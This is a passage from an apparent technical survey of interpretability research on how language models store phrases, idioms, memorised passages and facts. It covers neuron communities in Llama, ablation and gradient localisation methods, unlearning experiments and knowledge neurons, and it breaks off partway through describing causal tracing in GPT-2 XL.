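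An ensemble should also keep working when it loses a member. *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* reports that models kept 72% to 95% of their prediction accuracy when the researchers deleted a layer or swapped two neighbouring ones, except at the ends of the network. GPT-2 was more robust than Pythia, perhaps because OpenAI trained it with dropout, which encourages redundancy by setting random activations to zero. But this experiment removed whole layers and doesn't identify any group of neurons that share a task.

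*Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (Shilov, Fel and colleagues, 2026) describes a search for such groups in Llama-3.1-8B, a model with gated layers and 14,336 neurons in each of its 32 layers. The researchers did not decide in advance what the groups should do. They call a group of neurons that repeatedly influence predictions together a neuron community.

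They began with attribution. They ran ten million prompts from educational web pages, Wikipedia and mathematical text through the model, along with about half a million prompts from smaller sources such as computer code and quiz questions. At the last token of each prompt, they gave every neuron the score

$$\left| h\,\frac{\partial \log p(\hat{y})}{\partial h} \right|$$

where *h* is the neuron's activation and *ŷ* is the model's top prediction. They kept the five neurons with the highest scores in each layer. As a check, they tried the method on arithmetic prompts for which earlier work had identified between 15 and 28 important neurons in one layer. The 40 neurons with the highest average scores included 61% to 93% of them, depending on the task.

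The researchers then built a graph by connecting neurons that often appeared in the top five for the same prompts. Two neurons that each appear there very often will share many prompts by chance, so the researchers weighted each connection by how many standard deviations the number of shared prompts was above the number expected from the neurons' separate frequencies. Suppose two neurons each make the top five for 10,000 of the ten million prompts. If they were unrelated, we would expect them to share about ten prompts, with a standard deviation of about three. The researchers kept only connections of at least eight standard deviations, which in this example would require about 35 shared prompts.

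The Leiden community-detection algorithm divided this graph into groups of closely connected neurons. A resolution setting determines how strong the connections within a group have to be, so a higher setting gives smaller groups. No single setting suits every behaviour, so the researchers pooled the groups from six settings. They discarded groups with more than 128 neurons and set aside 17 "always on" neurons, which were among the most important for over 20% of prompts.

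Up to this point the groups are only candidates, because neurons can be important for the same prompts without doing the same job. The researchers therefore tested each group on about ten million new prompts. They altered activations only at the last token and measured the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the model's normal prediction *p* and its altered prediction *q*:

$$D_{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_w p(w) \log \frac{p(w)}{q(w)}$$

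The divergence is 0 if nothing changes. If the model gave a word a probability of 1 and the change cuts that to *q*, the divergence is −log *q*, so a fall to one half gives about 0.7 and a fall to 0.82 gives 0.2. A group passed the test for a prompt if it met three conditions in some set of its layers.

- Setting the group's neurons to zero changes the prediction by at least 0.7 (the group is necessary).
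- Setting all other feed-forward neurons in those layers to zero, apart from the always-on ones, changes it by at most 0.2 (the group is sufficient).
- Setting the group to zero as well changes it by at least 0.7, which shows that those layers matter for the prompt in the first place.

"Sufficient" here means only that a group of neurons can replace the rest of its own feed-forward layers. The attention layers and all other feed-forward layers keep working throughout.

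### Six neurons after "an"

One community of neurons in Llama is active one step later than the GPT-2 neuron for "an". It favours words that begin with a vowel when the text already ends in "an". After "Diagnostic services play an", Llama predicts "essential" with a probability of 0.75. Without the community, its top prediction is "crucial", which fits the meaning but not the article.

The community passed all three tests on 20,339 prompts, 99.7% of which end in the article "an". To see how often the community matters when the article is present, Shilov and colleagues sampled another 8,000 prompts ending in "an", whether or not the community had passed the tests on them. They studied six of the community's neurons, one each in layers 2, 5, 8, 12, 13 and 14.

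| Neurons set to zero in the six layers | Median KL divergence | Average change in the top word's probability |
|---|---|---|
| The six community neurons | 4.99 | 0.42 |
| All neurons except the four always-on ones | 3.15 | 0.38 |
| All neurons except the community and the four always-on ones | 0.053 | 0.08 |

The top word's normal probability averaged 0.57, so a change of 0.42 is large. Removing six random neurons instead left most predictions nearly unchanged. On most of these prompts, ten neurons could substitute for all 86,016 in the six layers.

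Removing only the six neurons did more harm than removing almost everything in their layers. This may be because many of the other neurons promote words with a suitable meaning, whatever their first letter, and the six normally suppress those that begin with a consonant. For a few prompts, removing the community hardly changed the result. These include common expressions such as "to give you an example", where other parts of the model can presumably supply the last word without the vowel rule.

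This is the clearest causal evidence so far that a few feed-forward neurons control which words follow a given word. But the neurons apply a rule that covers thousands of continuations rather than storing one sequence.

### How much each neuron matters

Shilov and colleagues then tested all 64 subsets of the six neurons on 100 prompts where the community had passed. For each subset, they removed the other neurons in the six layers, again except the always-on ones.

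| Community neurons kept | Average KL divergence |
|---|---|
| All six | 0.06 |
| Any five | 0.06–0.07 |
| Layers 5 and 14 | 0.07 |
| Layers 5 and 12 | about 0.2 |
| Layers 2, 8, 12 and 13 | 0.65 |
| Layer 14 only | 0.68 |
| Layers 2, 8 and 13 | 2.20 |
| None | 4.56 |

Of the six neurons in the community, the one in layer 14 has the strongest effect on its own, and together with the one in layer 5 it has nearly the same effect as all six. But ablating only one of the six, whichever it is, changes little, so a researcher who ablated them one at a time would conclude that none of them matters.

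The York and Jersey example works differently, because both of its neurons are needed. Suppose instead that three neurons each add 2 to the score for "Jersey", while the rest of the model gives "York" a score of 3. Any two of the neurons are enough to put "Jersey" first, so removing one leaves the prediction the same, but removing two changes it to "York". Shilov and colleagues call this redundant voting, with votes of unequal weight.

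The neurons' contributions may not be independent. The neuron in layer 5 could work partly by raising the activation of the one in layer 14, since whatever it adds to the residual stream is part of the later neuron's input. That can't be its only effect, because the neurons in layers 5 and 12 complete the phrase well without the one in layer 14. The subset experiment shows which combinations of neurons are enough, but not how the neurons affect each other.

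Redundancy also varies widely between communities. In one community of seven neurons, which copies names from earlier in the text, removing a single neuron in layer 23 raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

### Communities for common phrases

A group of six neurons in layers 12 to 29 promotes the phrase "each other". After "farmers often come together to help", Llama predicts "each" with a probability of 0.81. Without the group, its top prediction is "their", at 0.67. The group promotes "each" only when the word begins this phrase, so its effect depends on more than how likely "each" is. The WikiText-103 neuron whose top word is "each" may play a similar role.

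Other communities complete the phrase "made up", select "is" or "are" after "there", finish LaTeX commands, or close parentheses. One pair of neurons in layer 29 suppresses the word "fraction" and its variants. To see how common each type is, Shilov and colleagues had a language model, gpt-5.6-terra, sort 5,281 communities into eight classes. For each community, they supplied up to 100 prompts, with Llama's predictions before and after removing the community.

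| Class | Share of communities | Share of covered prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Common phrases | 42.3% | 31.3% |
| Holding down a particular word | 19.5% | 19.6% |
| Layout, punctuation and code | 9.3% | 19.4% |
| Vocabulary of one topic | 9.0% | 3.0% |
| Finishing a split word | 8.0% | 6.0% |
| Copying, recall and arithmetic | 3.7% | 2.9% |
| Grammar | 2.9% | 15.3% |
| Other | 5.3% | 2.5% |

The largest class, "common phrases", is weaker evidence that neurons store word sequences than it first appears, because it combines four labels and only one of them is for fixed expressions like "each other". The other three cover a word that follows a family of triggers, a word with several possible continuations (such as "demand" before "of", "for" or "to"), and a choice between near-synonyms. The share of communities that complete one fixed phrase must therefore be lower than 42.3%, but the published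 table doesn't list it separately.

The second column gives shares of only those prompts that some classified community covers. All 5,281 communities come from one resolution setting, at which communities covered 5.7% of the new prompts, so phrase communities account for less than 2% of all prompts. Grammar shows the opposite pattern, with few communities that each cover many prompts, as we would expect of a rule like the one for "an".

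Shilov and colleagues warn that the labels may be inaccurate or too broad and cite the errors that Huang and colleagues found in automated descriptions of GPT-2 XL neurons. They treat the classes as an illustration and base their main claim on the causal tests.

### How many predictions the communities cover

With all six resolution settings combined, at least one community passed the tests on 10.3% of the new prompts. To pass, a community has to account for what at least one layer contributes, not for the whole prediction. The share falls to 8.7% if it must account for at least four layers, and to 3.3% for twelve. Communities of at most 16 neurons cover 6.7% of the prompts.

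With thousands of groups and many sets of layers, some groups could pass by luck. The researchers therefore shuffled neurons between groups within each layer, keeping each group's size and the layers it spans the same. In a smaller experiment with one million prompts, the shuffled groups covered 2.9% of prompts, compared with 9.9% for the real ones. This baseline is demanding because it uses neurons that the search had already found to be important, and some shuffled groups may pass because they contain a single strong neuron. The grouping itself seems to account for about seven percentage points, and the real groups leave roughly nine in ten prompts unexplained.

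In the same experiment, the researchers repeated the search using simpler scores instead of attribution. Choosing neurons by gradient alone gave a coverage of 6.3%. Choosing them by activation size gave 2.7%, slightly less than the shuffled groups. At least in Llama, how strongly a neuron activates at a given position is therefore a poor indicator of whether it helps produce the prediction there.

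*Darkness Visible* (Balogh, 2026), a single-author preprint, describes five neurons in the last feed-forward layer of GPT-2 small that are nearly always active together and favour words such as "the", "in" and "and". On the 11% of tokens where one of them is strongly active, the five produce 54% of the size of the layer's output. Yet setting them to zero raised the model's perplexity (a measure of how badly it predicts text) by only 0.2%, from 31.79 to 31.86. Ten other neurons produced 23% of the output's size on those tokens, and removing them raised perplexity by 1.3%. The effect of removing the five is small partly because it is averaged over all tokens, and they matter more in some contexts than in others. Still, choosing a group by its joint activity would have picked the less important one.

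### What the search can miss

A behaviour for which the method finds no community isn't necessarily spread over thousands of neurons. Shilov and colleagues suggest that the ten million prompts may instead contain too few examples, that attribution may fail to pick out the right neurons, or that the algorithm may put them in different groups. At any one resolution, each neuron can belong to only one group, although a neuron that promotes "as" could well take part in several phrases. Frequent behaviours are also easier to find, so common phrases are prominent in the results partly because they are common.

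The search covers only the last token, and this limitation matters most for phrases. In "2+5=", some neurons may process the digits at their own positions, where the search would miss them. It would also miss neurons that respond to "New" in "the New York office", because they activate at an earlier token.

Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, studied how Pythia-1b chooses between "is" and "are" after texts like "The key to the cabinet", where the verb depends on a word several positions back. They ranked neurons by attribution, then tested the top ones by replacing their activations either with their averages or with the activations from the matching plural text, "The keys to the cabinet". By the end of training, 18 of the model's 131,072 feed-forward neurons and one attention head carried most of the information about whether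 the subject was singular or plural. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, needed about 100 neurons to control the model's behaviour on a standard test of the same kind, which is similar to the number of sparse autoencoder features needed.

Yao and colleagues also tracked the group of neurons during training. After 2,000 of its 143,000 training steps, Pythia-1b chose the right verb in 99% of sentence pairs, using a much larger and more diffuse set of neurons than it did later. The group then shrank and a different attention head took over carrying the number to the verb, while accuracy stayed roughly the same.

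## Recall of idioms and memorised passages

Llama has neurons that complete "each other", but this phrase is so common that it is hard to tell whether the model has memorised it or is following a grammatical rule. Idioms are a better test of memory. The word "molehill" cannot be worked out from the meaning of "make a mountain out of a", so a model that supplies it has almost certainly been trained on the phrase. In *Understanding Transformer Memorization Recall Through Idioms*, Haviv, Cohen and colleagues (2022) gave GPT-2 and BERT the same idioms to complete and tracked how the models' predictions of the missing word developed from layer to layer. Later studies looked for the parts of models that produce much longer texts, such as licence notices, word for word.

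### Idioms that a model has to remember

Haviv and colleagues set two criteria for a sequence that can test recall. The last word must be the only correct continuation, whatever text comes before the sequence. That word must also depend on the whole sequence, so that changing or removing any part of the prompt would allow other continuations. "Crying over spilt" meets both criteria. Its meaning alone would allow "wine" or "juice", and only the idiom requires "milk". "It's raining cats and" fails the second criterion because a model could guess "dogs" from "cats".

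The researchers collected English idioms from three existing datasets and a language-learning website, then removed 55.7% of them with three filters.

- The first removed idioms of fewer than four words, because a prompt like "break a" can continue with "window" or "promise" as well as "leg". This accounted for 48.5% of the collection.
- The second removed idioms whose last word could be guessed from a fragment. If at least three of four language models predicted the word from one to four words of the prompt, the idiom was out. This removed another 6.1%, including "go back to the drawing board".
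- The third removed 1.6% because the last word was too similar in meaning to another word in the idiom, judging by their word vectors.

This left 814 idioms with an average length of 4.7 words. An idiom counts as memorised if the model's top prediction is the correct last word, or its first token if the model splits the word.

| Model | Idioms completed | Share |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 364 | 44.7% |
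| GPT-2 large | 392 | 48.2% |
| BERT-base | 230 | 28.3% |
| BERT-large | 305 | 37.5% |

The larger model of each kind completes more idioms, but the gap between GPT-2 and BERT is harder to interpret. BERT received the prompt followed by one mask and a full stop. If BERT's vocabulary splits "molehill" into two tokens, there is no room for the second, so the correct first token fits poorly. GPT-2 and BERT were also trained on different texts.

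The filters keep an idiom even if GPT-2 medium can predict its last word from a fragment, as long as no more than one of the other three models can. Some of the 364 completions may therefore depend on a stored bigram or trigram rather than the whole idiom. Haviv and colleagues also acknowledge that a model that fails to complete an idiom may still have stored part of it.

In *Memorization or Reasoning?*, Kim, Shin and colleagues (2025) applied similar filters to idioms in six languages and tested newer models. The share of English idioms they completed ranged from 67% for GPT-4o to 80% for Aya-Expanse-32B. These figures are not comparable with those for GPT-2 because the test was easier. GPT-4o needed just one correct answer in five attempts, and Aya needed the right token to be among its top five. Completing an idiom is also different from understanding it. GPT-4o chose the right meaning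 for 96% of the English idioms it could complete, but also for 90% of those it couldn't.

### First the rank, then the probability

Haviv and colleagues applied vocabulary projection to the residual stream after every layer and recorded the probability of the word that the model finally predicted, along with its rank among all words. For comparison, they did the same for idioms that the model got wrong and for short extracts from Wikipedia.

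The models recalled memorised idioms in two phases. In the lower layers, the predicted word climbed from a rank in the thousands almost to first place, while its probability stayed close to zero. In GPT-2 large, this phase lasted until about layer 20 of 36, where the probability was still below 0.1. The probability then rose steeply and ended above 0.6 in all four models. For the other texts, the phases were less distinct and the final probability was only about 0.2.

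The two phases could come from a single mechanism. Suppose one word scores higher than 50,000 others, which all have the same score, and its lead grows by 3 at each step.

| Lead in score | Rank | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 0.04% |
| 6 | 1 | 0.8% |
| 9 | 1 | 14% |
| 12 | 1 | 76% |

The score rises steadily, but the softmax turns this into a probability that stays flat for a long stretch and then jumps. A sharp rise in probability therefore doesn't show that the later layers do anything new.

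The comparison with other texts has a similar weakness. The researchers selected the memorised idioms because the model got them right, and models tend to be more confident when they are right. They also report average ranks, which a few extreme cases can dominate. In GPT-2 medium, the average starting rank was about 6,000 for memorised idioms and 3,000 for the others, yet 55% of the memorised idioms belonged to a group that started close to the top. On a logarithmic scale, the starting ranks differ much less.

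Haviv and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell memorised idioms from the rest, to check whether the layer-by-layer pattern carries information beyond the final probability. With the probabilities from all layers of GPT-2 medium, the classifier was right 84.6% of the time, compared with 79.5% when it had only the final probability. For BERT-base, the figures were 84.2% and 77.7%. For GPT-2 large, they were 84.0% and 83.3%, so the earlier layers added almost nothing in that model.

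### Removing neurons during recall

Vocabulary projection may misrepresent early layers, so Haviv and colleagues also ran ablations. They chose 100 idioms that GPT-2 medium completes correctly and altered one, two or three neighbouring layers at a time. In each layer, they ranked the 4,096 neurons by the size of their activation times the length of their value vector. They then set either the top ten neurons or all the others to zero and counted how often the predicted word changed.

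Removing the top ten neurons in a layer had a large effect only in the first layer. Removing the other 4,086 changed every prediction in the first layer and many in the next few. The effect fell steeply until about layer 10, after which the predicted word rarely changed, though ablating three of the upper layers still lowered its probability by up to 33%. Haviv and colleagues conclude that GPT-2 retrieves the word in its early layers and that the later layers mostly add confidence.

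The experiment does not establish that recall depends on many weak neurons rather than a few strong ones. The ten largest contributions are only a small share of a layer's total, so the experiment compares removing very little of a layer with removing nearly all of it. If six neurons with moderate contributions were responsible for "box" after "think outside the", they would be among the other 4,086, and the result would look the same as if thousands of neurons had each contributed a little. Attribution would be a better way to choose which neurons to remove, since in Llama it found influential groups that activation size missed.

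The experiment also doesn't separate damage to recall from damage to the model in general, because Haviv and colleagues ablated neurons only on memorised idioms, not on Wikipedia text. This matters most for the first layer. Chang and Bergen found that GPT-2 depends heavily on that layer for ordinary bigrams, so removing it would probably ruin almost any prediction. With the first layer removed, the right word dropped more than 6,000 places. When the 4,086 neurons in each of layers 2 to 4 were removed, it dropped only about 60 places on average, out of more than 50,000. The model no longer ranked the right word first, but still ranked it far above most others.

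A good control would use ordinary predictions with the same confidence as the idioms. A word with a probability of 0.6 is usually much more probable than any alternative, so it can remain the top prediction after damage that would displace a word at 0.2. This may partly explain the small effect of the upper layers.

### Passages recited word for word

Models can also recite much longer texts. In *Localizing Paragraph Memorization in Language Models*, Stoehr, Gordon and colleagues (2024) studied GPT-Neo 125M, a 12-layer model similar in size to GPT-2 small. It was trained on the Pile, a public collection of English text and code, so the researchers could check what the model had copied. They gave it the first 50 tokens of a passage and let it choose the most likely next token 50 times in a row. They counted the passage as memorised if all 50 tokens matched the original. Of 13,450 passages,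 442 met this criterion, including a newsletter sign-up form, a trademark notice from Major League Baseball and pieces of JavaScript.

The researchers then replaced one token of the prompt at a time with a random one. In one passage, changing the word "email" about 20 tokens before the end of the prompt made the model lose 45 of the 50 matching tokens. On average, though, memorised passages were harder to disrupt this way than other passages.

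Stoehr and colleagues computed the gradient of the passage's probability with respect to each weight to find the weights responsible. For memorised passages, the gradients were smaller overall but more concentrated in the lower layers, in both attention and feed-forward weights. One attention head in layer 1 (counting from 0) stood out, and it attends mainly to the rarest words in the prompt. Its attention to a token had a correlation of −0.97 with how common the token is. The researchers suggest that the model may identify a passage by its set of rare words, then use that set as a query to look up the rest.

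They also tested whether changing the weights they had found could remove a passage. Training only the 0.1% of weights with the largest gradients made the model forget memorised passages at least as well as training all the weights, and did less harm to other passages. Training a random 0.1% did not work. So the gradients identify weights that can be changed to block a recitation. This doesn't prove that the passage is stored in those weights, because disrupting any step needed for the recitation would also block it.

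### How much of a passage is stored

A model can reproduce a passage exactly without storing all of it. Huang, Yang and Potts (2024), in *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, tested this with Pythia, a family of models whose training data and intermediate versions are public. They continued training two copies of a partly trained Pythia model, one on the normal training data and the other on the same data with new passages inserted at regular intervals. The first copy shows what the model would do if it had never been trained on those passages.

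For the smallest model, with 160 million parameters, the analysis covered 2,000 tokens from 120 memorised passages. A copy of the model not trained on the passages predicted about a quarter of these tokens correctly, so predicting them did not require memory of the passage.

Another experiment tested how much the remaining tokens depended on the prompt. The researchers replaced the residual stream at one prompt position and layer with one from unrelated text and checked whether the next memorised token changed. Some tokens depended on nearby words in the recited text rather than on any part of the prompt. For instance, a closing bracket depended on the opening one. No single position or layer held the whole passage. Most tokens that did depend on the prompt relied on representations from the middle layers.

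Huang, Yang and Potts then asked whether recitation needs special weights. They copied internal vectors from the model that had memorised a passage into the one that hadn't, and measured how often the second model produced the next memorised token. For a feed-forward layer, they compared three versions of this experiment:

$$R = \frac{p_{in} - p_{none}}{p_{out} - p_{none}}$$

Here $p_{none}$ is the success rate when they copy the surrounding vectors but not the feed-forward layer's input or output. For $p_{in}$ they also copy the layer's input, and the second model's own weights compute the output. For $p_{out}$ they copy the output too. If the three rates are 20%, 50% and 70%, *R* is 0.6, so weights that never learned the passage reproduce 60% of the layer's effect.

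*R* was above 50% for most layers, so the memorising model was largely using general abilities that both copies share. *R* was only about 30% in feed-forward layers 1 and 3 (counting from 0) and in attention layers 1 and 4, so these layers are the most likely to hold information specific to the passages. Copying vectors at a single layer often made the second model produce the next one or two memorised tokens, but almost never four.

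In the same study, passages with their tokens in random order were harder to memorise than the originals for most of the models tested. This makes it less likely that models look up passages by their rare words alone. If they did, the shuffled passages should have been easy to memorise, because they contain the same rare words in highly unusual combinations. Models also needed repetition. After a single exposure, even a Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters could recite only about 12 tokens, although conditions were more favourable than in normal training.

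### Do localisation methods find the right neurons?

Each of these studies relies on a method for locating stored text, which can produce a clear but wrong result. In *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?*, Chang, Thomason and Jia (2023) devised two tests of such methods. In the first, they trained a new piece of information into a small, known set of weights in models including GPT-2 and GPT-2 XL, then checked whether a method found those weights. In the second, they took a text that the model had memorised in its original training, dropped out the neurons that a method identified, and measured how much of the text this deleted.

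The first test has a known right answer, but the planted information may be stored more neatly than anything a model learns normally. The second uses naturally memorised text but has no known right answer to compare with. According to *Mitigating Memorization in LLMs using Activation Steering* (2025), the methods can find neurons that contribute to a memorised text, but removing these neurons often affects other memorised texts too, so they are not always specific to one text.

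A model that has stopped producing a memorised passage may still reproduce some of it when the prompt is altered. Huang, Yang and Potts used three published methods to make GPT-Neo 125M forget passages, then tested each one with about 1,000 altered prompts that started or ended at a different point or replaced a word with a similar one. The table shows how many of the 50 tokens still matched on average, using the best result for each kind of altered prompt.

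| Method | Original prompt | Shifted prompts | Similar words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training the model against the passage | 19 | 35 | 31 |
| Training only selected weights | 23 | 36 | 34 |
| Removing selected neurons | 4 | 14 | 11 |

Comparing one prompt with the best of hundreds should produce some increase. Still, with the first two methods, the share of passages the model could recite in full rose from 22% to 56%. Removing neurons worked best by this measure, but the model often responded to the altered prompts with repetitive text. The low scores after removal may partly reflect general damage, a problem that also affects the idiom ablations.

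Dankers and Titov (2024), in *Generalisation First, Memorisation Second?*, tested four methods for locating memorised examples in BERT-base, GPT-Neo 125M and two other 12-layer models. They trained the models to classify texts and gave 15% of the training examples wrong labels, which a model can learn only by memorising them. To check the methods, they let only two layers learn from the wrong labels, so they knew which layers stored them.

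Two of the methods replace layers, either with layers from a model trained on correct labels or with retrained ones, and check whether the memorised labels disappear. Both found the right layers almost every time. The layer ranked first by gradients was correct in just over 60% of cases, compared with 17% for a random guess. In Pythia, gradients did little better than guessing. Dankers and Titov warn that their test favours methods that work layer by layer, and Stoehr and colleagues computed their GPT-Neo gradients differently and for a different kind of memory. Even so, the result is a reason for caution about those gradients.

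When all layers could learn from the wrong labels, the memory of those labels was spread across layers. Replacing one layer usually erased less than 15% of it. In two tasks examined closely in OPT, erasing it completely required replacing seven to ten of the 12 layers. The layers that mattered most varied with the task, and deeper layers mattered more in tasks where the model also did well on new examples.

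### Why the studies point to different layers

Haviv and colleagues and Stoehr and colleagues linked memorised text to the network's lower layers, but Menta, Agrawal and Agarwal (2025) linked it to the highest layers, where switching off attention reduced recitation with little loss of performance on other tasks.

Dentan, Buscaldi and Vanier (2025) argue in *Guess or Recall?* that these studies mixed two kinds of passage. They examined 64-token texts from the Pile in which three Pythia models (2.8 to 12 billion parameters) could produce the second half exactly from the first. The researchers call a text *guessed* if at least about half of the second part follows from the first, for instance because it repeats a pattern, and they call the other memorised texts *recalled*.

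Small image-recognition networks, trained to sort texts using only a language model's attention patterns, distinguished guessed, recalled and non-memorised texts with an F1 score of at least 89% for each class. An earlier scheme, with four classes based partly on how often a text appears in the training data, scored only 65% on its worst class. For guessed texts, the most informative attention was in the lower layers, around layer 6 of the 12B model, and often linked a token to an earlier repetition. For recalled texts, it was in the last layers and linked each token to the few just before it.

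Guessing may explain much of the disagreement. Dentan and colleagues found that 54% of the memorised passages that Stoehr and colleagues used were computer code, whose strict syntax makes it easier to guess. Lower layers may therefore have seemed important partly because the model was guessing these passages rather than recalling them. This explanation fits idioms less well, because Haviv and colleagues filtered out those that a model could guess and still found that the early layers mattered most.

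Evidence from attention patterns is also limited, because repetitive text produces repetitive attention whether or not the model uses that attention to recite. A network could therefore recognise a guessed text from its structure alone. Dentan and colleagues ran no ablations and left out feed-forward layers.

The studies also measure different things, as a comparison of their methods shows.

| Study | What the model remembers | Method | Most important layers |
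|---|---|---|---|
| Haviv and colleagues | Last word of an idiom | Ablating feed-forward neurons | First ten of 24 |
| Stoehr and colleagues | 50 tokens | Gradients of all weights | Lower |
| Huang, Yang and Potts | Inserted passages | Copying vectors between models | A few lower layers differ most |
| Dankers and Titov | Wrong labels | Replacing layers | Spread out, depending on the task |
| Dentan and colleagues | 32 tokens | Classifying attention patterns | Lower if guessed, last if recalled |

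Several of these results can be true at once. A lower attention head could pick out the distinctive words of a prompt, feed-forward layers just above it could add information about the passage, and attention in the last layers could keep the words in the right order. Ablating any of these components might stop the recitation. An experiment on only attention or only feed-forward neurons can't find the other part of the mechanism, such as text stored in a feed-forward layer or the attention heads that activate its neurons.

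### Separating memorisation by curvature

All of these methods start from particular weights, neurons or layers. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) instead looked for directions in the feed-forward weights of OLMo-2 7B, an open model with public training data. A direction is a way of changing many weights together, and its curvature describes how sharply the model's prediction error (the loss) rises as the weights move along it.

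Earlier work had found that the loss is sharply curved around a memorised example. Merullo and colleagues point out that the direction of this curvature differs from one example to the next. Suppose one direction has a curvature of 100 for a single memorised text and 0 for 999 others, while another has a curvature of 1 for all 1,000. The first direction has an average curvature of 0.1 and the second has an average of 1. Directions that are sharply curved for only one text therefore look flatter on average than directions that are moderately curved for many.

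A 7-billion-parameter model has far too many weights to compute this curvature exactly. The researchers used an approximation that needs only two sets of statistics for each weight matrix *W*, which they collected from about 20 million tokens. One describes how the inputs to the matrix vary and the other how the gradients at its output vary. Each gives a set of perpendicular directions, $v_j$ for inputs and $u_i$ for outputs, with a number for how strongly each one occurs ($\mu_j$ and $\lambda_i$). The matrix is then a sum over pairs:

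$$W = \sum_{i,j} C_{ij}\, u_i v_j^\top, \qquad \text{curvature of pair } (i,j) \approx \lambda_i \mu_j$$

A pair has high curvature if many texts produce inputs along $v_j$ and the loss is sensitive to outputs along $u_i$. To remove memorised text, the researchers keep the highest-curvature pairs that together make up a chosen share of the total curvature, and delete the rest.

Memorised and ordinary texts both use these directions, but to different degrees. At the input to the feed-forward layer in layer 22, the flattest half of the directions was 23% more active on memorised text, and the most curved tenth was 26% more active on ordinary text. Deleting the flat directions still reduced recitation as much as a recent method that needs examples of the text the model should forget. Deletion also removed far more of the memorised text that neither method had targeted, and left the model better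 at predicting other text than that method did.

This challenges Huang, Yang and Potts's view that memorised text is so closely tied to a model's general abilities that removing it without harm will be very difficult. But the edit also made the model worse at arithmetic and at recalling facts, while it largely preserved logical reasoning and the ability to answer questions whose answers are in the prompt. Memorised passages therefore seem to share weight directions with some useful abilities but not others.

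The result also suggests that memorised text could be fairly separate from the rest of the model without any neuron being devoted to it, because a pair $u_i v_j^\top$ generally changes the weights of many neurons by small amounts. Ablating whole neurons would then always damage something else, as the tests by Chang and colleagues seem to have found.

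## Factual associations in BERT and GPT-2

A model can complete an idiom by remembering one string of words, but a fact can be worded in many ways. A model that has learned the capital of Ireland should supply "Dublin" whether the text says "The capital of Ireland is" or "Ireland's capital is". Researchers have therefore looked for neurons that contribute to recalling a fact however the prompt words it. They have found such neurons in BERT and have changed what GPT-2 XL writes about a chosen subject by editing one feed-forward matrix. They disagree about whether either result means that feed-forward layers store facts.

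### Knowledge neurons in BERT

In *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021) treated a fact as a subject, a relation and an answer, such as Ireland, capital and Dublin. They gave BERT-base cloze prompts, which are sentences with a mask in place of the answer. The prompts came from ParaRel, a dataset with several wordings for each relation. They dropped relations with fewer than four wordings, which left 27,738 facts in 34 relations, with an average of 8.63 wordings per relation.

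For each prompt, they calculated the attribution of every neuron at the masked position. Let $\bar{a}$ be a neuron's normal activation, and let *P*(*a*) be the probability of the correct answer when the researchers set that activation to *a*. The attribution is an integrated gradient, which they approximated in 20 steps:

$$\mathrm{Attr} = \bar{a}\int_0^1 P'(\alpha\,\bar{a})\,d\alpha \;\approx\; \frac{\bar{a}}{20}\sum_{k=1}^{20} P'\!\left(\tfrac{k}{20}\,\bar{a}\right)$$

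Here *P′* is the slope of *P*. The exact integral is the drop in probability from ablating that neuron alone.

Some neurons with high attribution respond to the wording of a prompt rather than the fact. To remove them, Dai and colleagues first kept the neurons that scored more than 20% of the highest attribution for a prompt, then only those that passed this threshold in more than 70% of the fact's prompts. For each relation, they raised or lowered the 70% cutoff in steps of five percentage points until the average fact had between two and five neurons. The average of 4.13 knowledge neurons per fact therefore reflects these settings and doesn't measure how many neurons a fact needs.

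The filter can remove a neuron that depends on one wording, but not a neuron that favours capital cities in general, because the answer to every prompt about Ireland's capital is a capital city. Two facts with the same relation shared an average of 1.23 knowledge neurons, about 30% of each fact's total, while facts with different relations shared almost none. The researchers compared these neurons with a second set that they chose by activation size, using the same filter.

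| | Chosen by attribution | Chosen by activation size |
|---|---|---|
| Change in the answer's probability with neurons at zero | −29.03% | −1.47% |
| Change with activations doubled | +31.17% | −1.27% |
| Neurons shared by two facts, same relation | 1.23 | 2.85 |
| Neurons shared by two facts, different relations | 0.09 | 1.92 |

The changes are relative, so a fall of 29% would take a probability of 0.60 to about 0.43. The probability was almost certain to fall, because attribution selects neurons whose removal lowers it. Doubling the activations is a more independent test, because the selection used no activations above the normal level. The weak results for activation size match what Shilov and colleagues later found in Llama.

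Dai and colleagues also collected web texts to see what activates the neurons. The average activation was 0.485 on texts that contain both the subject and the answer, with the answer masked, and 0.019 on texts that contain the subject, with a random word masked. This comparison varies the kind of word masked as well as the texts. The first mask hides a word such as a city name and the second could hide anything, so a neuron that responds to any missing city name would show the same difference.

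Their examples avoid this problem because each contains both the subject and the answer. The two knowledge neurons for Ireland's capital had their highest average activation, 6.36, on a text describing Dublin as "the capital and largest city of Ireland". Their lowest, −0.30, was on a text about enjoying the "Dublin experience" in "Ireland's famed city". But the researchers published such examples for only three facts.

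They then tried to change facts by editing the neurons' value vectors. They subtracted the word vector of the old answer from each value vector and added eight times the word vector of the new one. The new answer became BERT's top prediction in 34.4% of cases, compared with none when they edited random neurons. Random neurons are a weak control, though, because most of them have small activations at the masked position, so changing their value vectors hardly affects the residual stream. Adding a large multiple of the vector for "Rome" to any strongly active neuron should make "Rome" more likely, whether or not the neuron is related to Ireland.

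In another test, the researchers set the value vectors of a relation's 20 most common knowledge neurons to zero. For places of birth, this raised BERT's perplexity from 1,450 to 2,996, while its perplexity on other relations rose by only 1.1%. The neurons are therefore fairly specific to the relation. However, even before this change, BERT was about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 1,450 equally likely words, so it had little knowledge of birthplaces to erase.

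### Tracing a fact through GPT-2 XL

Dai and colleagues examined neurons only at the masked position, where BERT predicts the answer. A model could also retrieve a fact earlier, while it processes the subject's name. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, tested this in GPT-2 XL using causal tracing. This method uses three runs of the model to damage its information about the subject and then check which internal vectors can repair the prediction.

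1. In the clean run, the prompt is "The Space Needle is in downtown" and the model predicts "Seattle". The researchers record all internal vectors.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the word vectors of the subject, at three times the standard deviation of normal word vectors. The probability of "Seattle" falls.
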